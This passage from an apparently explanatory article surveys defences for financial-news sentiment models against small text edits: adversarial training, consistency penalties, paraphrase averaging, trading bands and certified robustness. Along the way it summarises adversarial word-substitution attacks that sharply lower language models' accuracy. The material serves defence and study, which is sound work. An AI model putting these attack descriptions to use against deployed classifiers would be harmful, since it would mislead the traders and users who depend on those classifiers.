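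Some of that knowledge is useful. Falling cocoa prices help a chocolate maker and hurt a cocoa grower, but a model given only "Company A" can't distinguish the two. Adding a short description, such as "a maker of frozen meals", would restore some of the information the mask removes.

Masking can also introduce errors. If the program replaces "Norvale Foods" but leaves "Norvale" later in the article, the model may treat one company as two. If a headline says that one company sued another and masking changes both names to "the company", the headline no longer shows which one sued. A masking program that matches exact spellings will also miss a name that contains Cyrillic letters, so the system should clean the text first.

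### Training on edited examples

A developer can train the model on both the original texts and edited copies with the same labels, so that it learns to give both versions the same answer. If the developer picks the edits at random, this is called data augmentation. In adversarial training, the developer searches for edits that fool the model as it learns, and trains it on those.

The most encouraging financial evidence comes from *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026), a study of online loans between individuals. Small neutral changes to a borrower's description of the loan could substantially alter a model's output. Adversarial training made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance, and the more robust models mispriced loans less.

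A news trader may not get the same result. A credit model can rely less on wording because lenders often have other information, such as the borrower's income and the size of the loan, whereas a model that scores headlines has only their text.

Schwab and Kriebel also tested topic modelling, which describes a text by how much of it concerns each of several topics, and found it more stable and easier to interpret. For trading, this method could discard too much information. A topic model might describe the original Norvale headline and material edit M ("raises" to "cuts") almost identically, because both are about profit forecasts.

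Experiments on other kinds of text show smaller gains and clearer drawbacks. Jia and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell to 8% when they replaced words with synonyms chosen to cause errors. In one case, changing "found" to "discovered" turned a negative prediction positive. Adding four randomly edited copies of each training review raised accuracy under this attack to 35%. Half the reviews had at least 10³¹ possible versions, so random copies could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

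Training a model on edits found by search doesn't necessarily make it much less sensitive. In Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, a language model called RoBERTa classified the sentiment of single sentences. One attack reduced its accuracy from 94.3% to 5.4%. After training on synonyms found by search, its accuracy under the same attack was only 9.6%, and its accuracy on unaltered sentences had fallen to 91.0%.

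Training on edited text can also harm a model if the edits change the meaning. *Exploring Robustness of Prefix Tuning in Noisy Data* (Balakrishnan, Fang and Zhu, 2022) altered training sentences from the Financial PhraseBank, apparently without changing their labels. Typing errors in 10% of the words lowered the models' F1 score (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by less than 2 points. Replacing words with their opposites lowered it by 26 to 30 points. In one example, a sentence about sales that "decreased by 10%" became one about an increase. If that sentence keeps its negative label, the model learns that rising sales are bad news.

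The experiment suggests that a few harmless mistakes in the training text barely reduce a model's performance, while treating material edits as neutral reduces it substantially. The experiment did not test whether the training made models more resistant to typing errors.

### Penalising different answers

Consistency training makes stability part of the training objective. For an article x and a neutral edit x′, the developer might minimise

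$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \left(f(x) - f(x')\right)^2$$

where f is the sentiment score and λ sets the weight on consistency. If the model scores the Norvale article at 0.80 and its version with neutral edit A ("said" to "stated") at 0.35, the squared difference is about 0.20. Training then pushes the two scores together. The penalty doesn't require a label, so the developer can use any article for which a neutral edit is available. But a model can eliminate the penalty by giving every article the same score, so λ must not be so large that training neglects the prediction error.

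Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta applied this idea to a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025). They asked it for job and investment advice in pairs of questions that differed only in the person's gender. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was higher when an answer had high entropy, a measure of how varied its symbols are, and when the answers to the two versions of a question had similar entropy.

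Entropy is a poor measure of whether two pieces of financial advice agree. "Buy A, sell B" and "Buy B, sell A" contain the same symbols in the same proportions, so they have equal entropy even though the trades are opposite.

The measured improvement was also weak. Before training, the average entropy for investment questions was 4.35 for the male versions and 4.56 for the female versions. Afterwards, it was 4.45 and 4.48. But the original gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and neither was the gap for job questions (p = 0.07). Of the 51 questions reported, three had a significant gap before training and two did afterwards. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% level. Consistency training may well work for trading models, but this study provides little evidence that it does.

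### Averaging over paraphrases or models

A trader who can't retrain a model can have a language model write several paraphrases of each article and then average their scores. Suppose an edit changes the score of a single version by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If the changes to n paraphrases have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

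Averaging a model's predictions over four paraphrases halves the spread caused by rewording, from a standard deviation of σ to σ/2, if the paraphrases change the prediction independently (ρ = 0). If the changes are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the spread falls only to 0.79σ, and a thousand paraphrases would reduce it only to about 0.71σ.

In the original worked example, the Norvale item's score had to fall by 0.42 to cancel the purchase. If σ is 0.2 and the changes follow a normal distribution, a single version has a 1.8% chance of falling that far. Averaging four paraphrases reduces the chance to about one in 75,000 if their changes are independent, but only to 0.4%, or one in 250, if the changes have a correlation of 0.5.

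A model will often make the same error on different paraphrases of an article. If three of the four paraphrases say that a company's loss "fell" or "dropped", and FinBERT mistakenly treats those words as bad news, averaging its predictions keeps most of the error.

Using several different models may help against random edits, since the errors that Zhang and colleagues caused with irrelevant text were largely independent between models. It may help less against edits found by searching for ones that change a prediction, because these often work on several models.

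Averaging preserves a correct response to real news. Every accurate paraphrase of an article with material edit M will include Norvale's forecast cut, so the average prediction should fall too. The main drawbacks are the added time and model calls. The paraphrases can also be wrong. If 2% change the meaning, about 8% of articles will have at least one bad paraphrase among four, though each bad one will have only a quarter of the weight.

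### Trading rules that resist small changes

The system can still stop a misreading at the last step, when it turns its combined score into an order. With a reversal band, it undoes a position only after the score moves back some distance past the level that triggered the trade. For example, the system could buy when the score rises above 0.05 but sell those shares only when it falls below 0.03.

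Suppose the system already owns Norvale shares and the combined score is 0.060. In the earlier example, edit A lowered the score to 0.049 and material edit M lowered it to 0.022. With a single threshold of 0.05, the system would sell after either edit, but with the band it keeps the shares after A and sells them after M, as a trader would want.

This works because the neutral edit had a smaller effect than the material one. If the trader had set the selling level at 0.02, the system would have ignored M too. On a day with nine headlines, changing one from "raises" to "cuts" would lower the combined score by only about 0.013, and the system would keep the shares even with the selling level at 0.03. A real cut would usually appear in several headlines, but the system might still react late.

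A band mainly prevents repeated buying and selling when a score hovers near the threshold. It doesn't help a system that doesn't yet own the shares. Edit A would still bring the score below 0.05 and prevent the purchase. A band can also prolong a mistake. If a misreading raises the score to 0.06 and the system buys, a corrected score of 0.04 the next day is too high to trigger a sale.

### Guarantees by voting

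The remedies so far make flips less common, but they don't show that a particular prediction is safe from them. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) presents a method that does. It was designed for images but also works on words.

To classify a 20-word headline, for example, the system hides all but five randomly chosen words, classifies what remains, and repeats this for many random selections. It then chooses the class with the most votes. Each word appears in 25% of the possible selections, so replacing one word can change at most 25% of the votes. If "positive" had 80% of the votes, it will still have at least 55%. In general, a class with more than 75% of the votes keeps its majority after any one-word replacement, regardless of how the classifier works or how an attacker chose the word.

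For a text of d words, of which the system keeps k in each selection and an editor replaces r, the largest share of votes that can change is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-r}{k} \bigg/ \binom{d}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of selections that contain none of the replaced words. A class is safe if it gets more than 50% + Δ of the votes. The table shows this threshold for a 20-word headline.

| Words kept | One word replaced | Two words replaced | Three words replaced |
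|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 75% | 94.7% | No guarantee possible |
| 10 | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible | No guarantee possible |

Keeping fewer words makes the guarantee easier to obtain but the text harder to classify. Keeping five words gives 15,504 possible selections, so a fast classifier could try them all. For longer texts, the system takes a random sample of selections and uses a cautious lower estimate of the winning class's share. The guarantee then holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The guarantee covers only replaced words, so it would not apply to edit B, which deletes words.

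Levine and Feizi's classifier for handwritten digits kept 45 of the 784 pixels and was still right about 97% of the time. For at least half the images, they could guarantee that no change to eight pixels would alter the classifier's answer.

Text is less suited to the method because a few words often determine its meaning. Zeng and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa. When they hid 90% of the words in news articles, the model still identified the topic correctly 91.1% of the time. They report that at least half its answers were safe against any change to five words. For sentiment, they report that at least half were safe against any change to two words when 70% of the words were hidden, with an accuracy of 83.3%. Accuracy was 92.4% with 30% hidden, but about 50% with 90% hidden, which is no better than guessing between positive and negative. With 90% hidden, if "love" is the only positive word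 in a sentence, it is usually hidden.

The reported number of words that can be changed safely seems to be one too high. When 70% of a 20-word sentence is hidden, two given words are both absent from only 48% of selections. Changing them could affect the other 52% and overturn even a unanimous vote, so the guarantee can cover one word at most. The published procedure counts up to the first number that fails the safety condition, then returns that number instead of the one before it.

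A second problem is that Zeng and colleagues get their less demanding condition by estimating how the selections that contain altered words would have voted, and they assume these vote much like the others. This assumption can fail for the most important words. Suppose 70% of the selections from a 20-word headline vote "positive", including every selection that contains "raises". Under their condition, the prediction is safe if one word changes. But replacing "raises" could change the vote of every selection that contains it. Those selections are 25% of the total, so "positive" could be left with 45%. The prediction would not count as safe under Levine and Feizi's stricter rule.

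Voting methods suit large models because they only require running the model, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. That paper also describes earlier work that randomly deletes tokens to guarantee answers against inserted text, which might help with a stray line in a news article. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents by relevance, a task similar to how some trading systems filter news before scoring it.

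### Guarantees for listed synonyms

The alternative is to guarantee stability only under a stated list of word substitutions, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits the response to any change of a given size. Jia and colleagues did this with interval bounds. For each word, they found the smallest and largest value of each number in the embeddings of its permitted synonyms. They then calculated how far these ranges could move the result of each layer. For example, if a layer computes 2a - b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final range contains only positive scores, no combination of the listed synonyms can make the prediction negative.

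The bounds are usually too wide to be useful unless the developer trains the model to keep them narrow. With that training, the network for film reviews was provably right under every permitted substitution for 74.2% of reviews. A search for damaging substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the guarantee was close to the best possible. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long.

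The model had been unsure about most of the reviews on which it still failed. It had been more than 70% confident in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. This is useful to a trader, who can trade less when the model is unsure.

Interval bounds become too loose for large models such as BERT. *SAFER* (2020) instead takes a vote over random synonym substitutions. With BERT, it guaranteed correct answers for 87.35% of film reviews from the same collection.

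### When the prediction ought to change

Levine and Feizi's voting guarantee has a serious drawback for trading, because it covers every replacement of a single word, including "raises" with "cuts". Suppose 80% of the classifier's votes on a 20-word version of the Norvale headline are positive. The guarantee then means that neutral rewording of one word can't flip the prediction, but also that the classifier will still call the headline positive when Norvale cuts its forecast. Three quarters of the selections leave out the changed word, so their votes stay the same.

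This is an example of excessive invariance, in which a model keeps its answer when the right answer has changed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) that the same image networks could be both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too insensitive to relevant ones. The researchers could alter the part of almost any image that determined its class without changing the network's internal activations. They attributed this partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a correct label even if the network ignores much of the evidence for it.

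Making a network more robust to small changes can make it more likely to miss changes that matter. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found this when comparing networks trained to resist small image perturbations with ordinary ones.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, its answer was guaranteed to stay the same if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered images within this limit, trying to change the digit that people saw. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Random guessing would have agreed about 10% of the time. The guarantee was mathematically correct,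 but it covered changes that should have altered the answer.

The conflict arises when the measured size of an edit doesn't match how much it changes the meaning. Replacing "raises" with "cuts" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a neutral paraphrase may change ten words and preserve it. A model whose prediction stays the same under any ten-word change will ignore the paraphrase but also miss the cut. Lowering the number of words doesn't solve this, because stability under any one-word change still makes the model miss the cut, and a limit of zero gives no protection against paraphrase.

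Tramèr and colleagues experimented mainly on simple images, and none of the studies discussed here measured the size of this trade-off for financial news. But Yang and colleagues' test of reversed earnings calls showed that a trading model can have the same fault.

### Choosing the allowed edits

A guarantee limited to a list of checked synonyms avoids the conflict in the Norvale example. If the list pairs "said" with "stated" but not "raises" with "cuts", the model can be stable under edit A and still respond to M. The protection then depends on the quality of the list.

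Lists of allowed word substitutions made for other purposes are not good enough for a trading model. Jia and colleagues give "best" and "better" as an example of an allowed substitution. Swapping them in a film review may preserve the sentiment, but "the best quarter in ten years" and "a better quarter" mean different things to an investor. Whether two words are interchangeable also depends on context. "Narrowed" and "fell" can mean the same thing when describing a loss, but "the gap between the two companies' sales narrowed" does not mean that their sales fell.

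A list of neutral edits should therefore come with a list of material ones. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020 that people who build a test set should make small changes to its examples that usually change the right answer. The altered examples form a contrast set. A trader could build one by, for example, replacing "raises" with "cuts", "profit" with "loss", and "above expectations" with "below expectations".

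Contrast sets were designed for testing, but a developer can also train on similar pairs. The training objective might include a penalty when the model's scores for "raises" and "cuts" differ by less than 1. If the model scored the original Norvale article at 0.80 and the version with M at 0.10, the difference would be only 0.70, so training would push the scores apart. The consistency penalty would still pull the scores for "said" and "stated" together, and the two penalties are compatible because they apply to different edits. Tramèr and colleagues also argue that adding suitable examples to the training data may reduce both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance.

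Adding material edits takes more work than adding synonyms, because people who know the industry must write or check the edits and decide how the answer should change. If the model predicts returns, they can't know what return would have followed a forecast cut that never happened, and may only be able to say that the prediction should be lower.

Even with good synonym lists, a model can't be stable everywhere. A headline might say profit "rose", "edged up" or "was little changed". Each phrase is close in meaning to the next, so a generous list might allow both substitutions. But the first headline is positive and the last is neutral, so a model that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them. Jia and colleagues limit the problem by comparing every substitute with the original word, so substitutions can't be chained. This keeps the set of allowed edits to each text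 small, but texts near the change from positive to neutral still can't all be guaranteed a stable prediction.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a more general limit. Suppose a distance measure placed every headline closer to all headlines with the same correct label than to any headline with a different one. Anyone with that measure could label every new headline correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so defining the measure is as hard as solving the whole classification problem.

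A trader can protect a model against known, ordinary edits without a complete measure of meaning. If a news agency's house style switches between "said" and "stated", the trader can check that the two words are interchangeable and add them to a list of swaps the model is trained to ignore. But an opponent can use words that aren't on the list. Zeng and colleagues point out that some attacks consider up to 50 synonyms for each word or generate new ones with a language model. A longer list would cover more of these swaps, but it would also be more likely to include a material edit, which the model would then learn to ignore.
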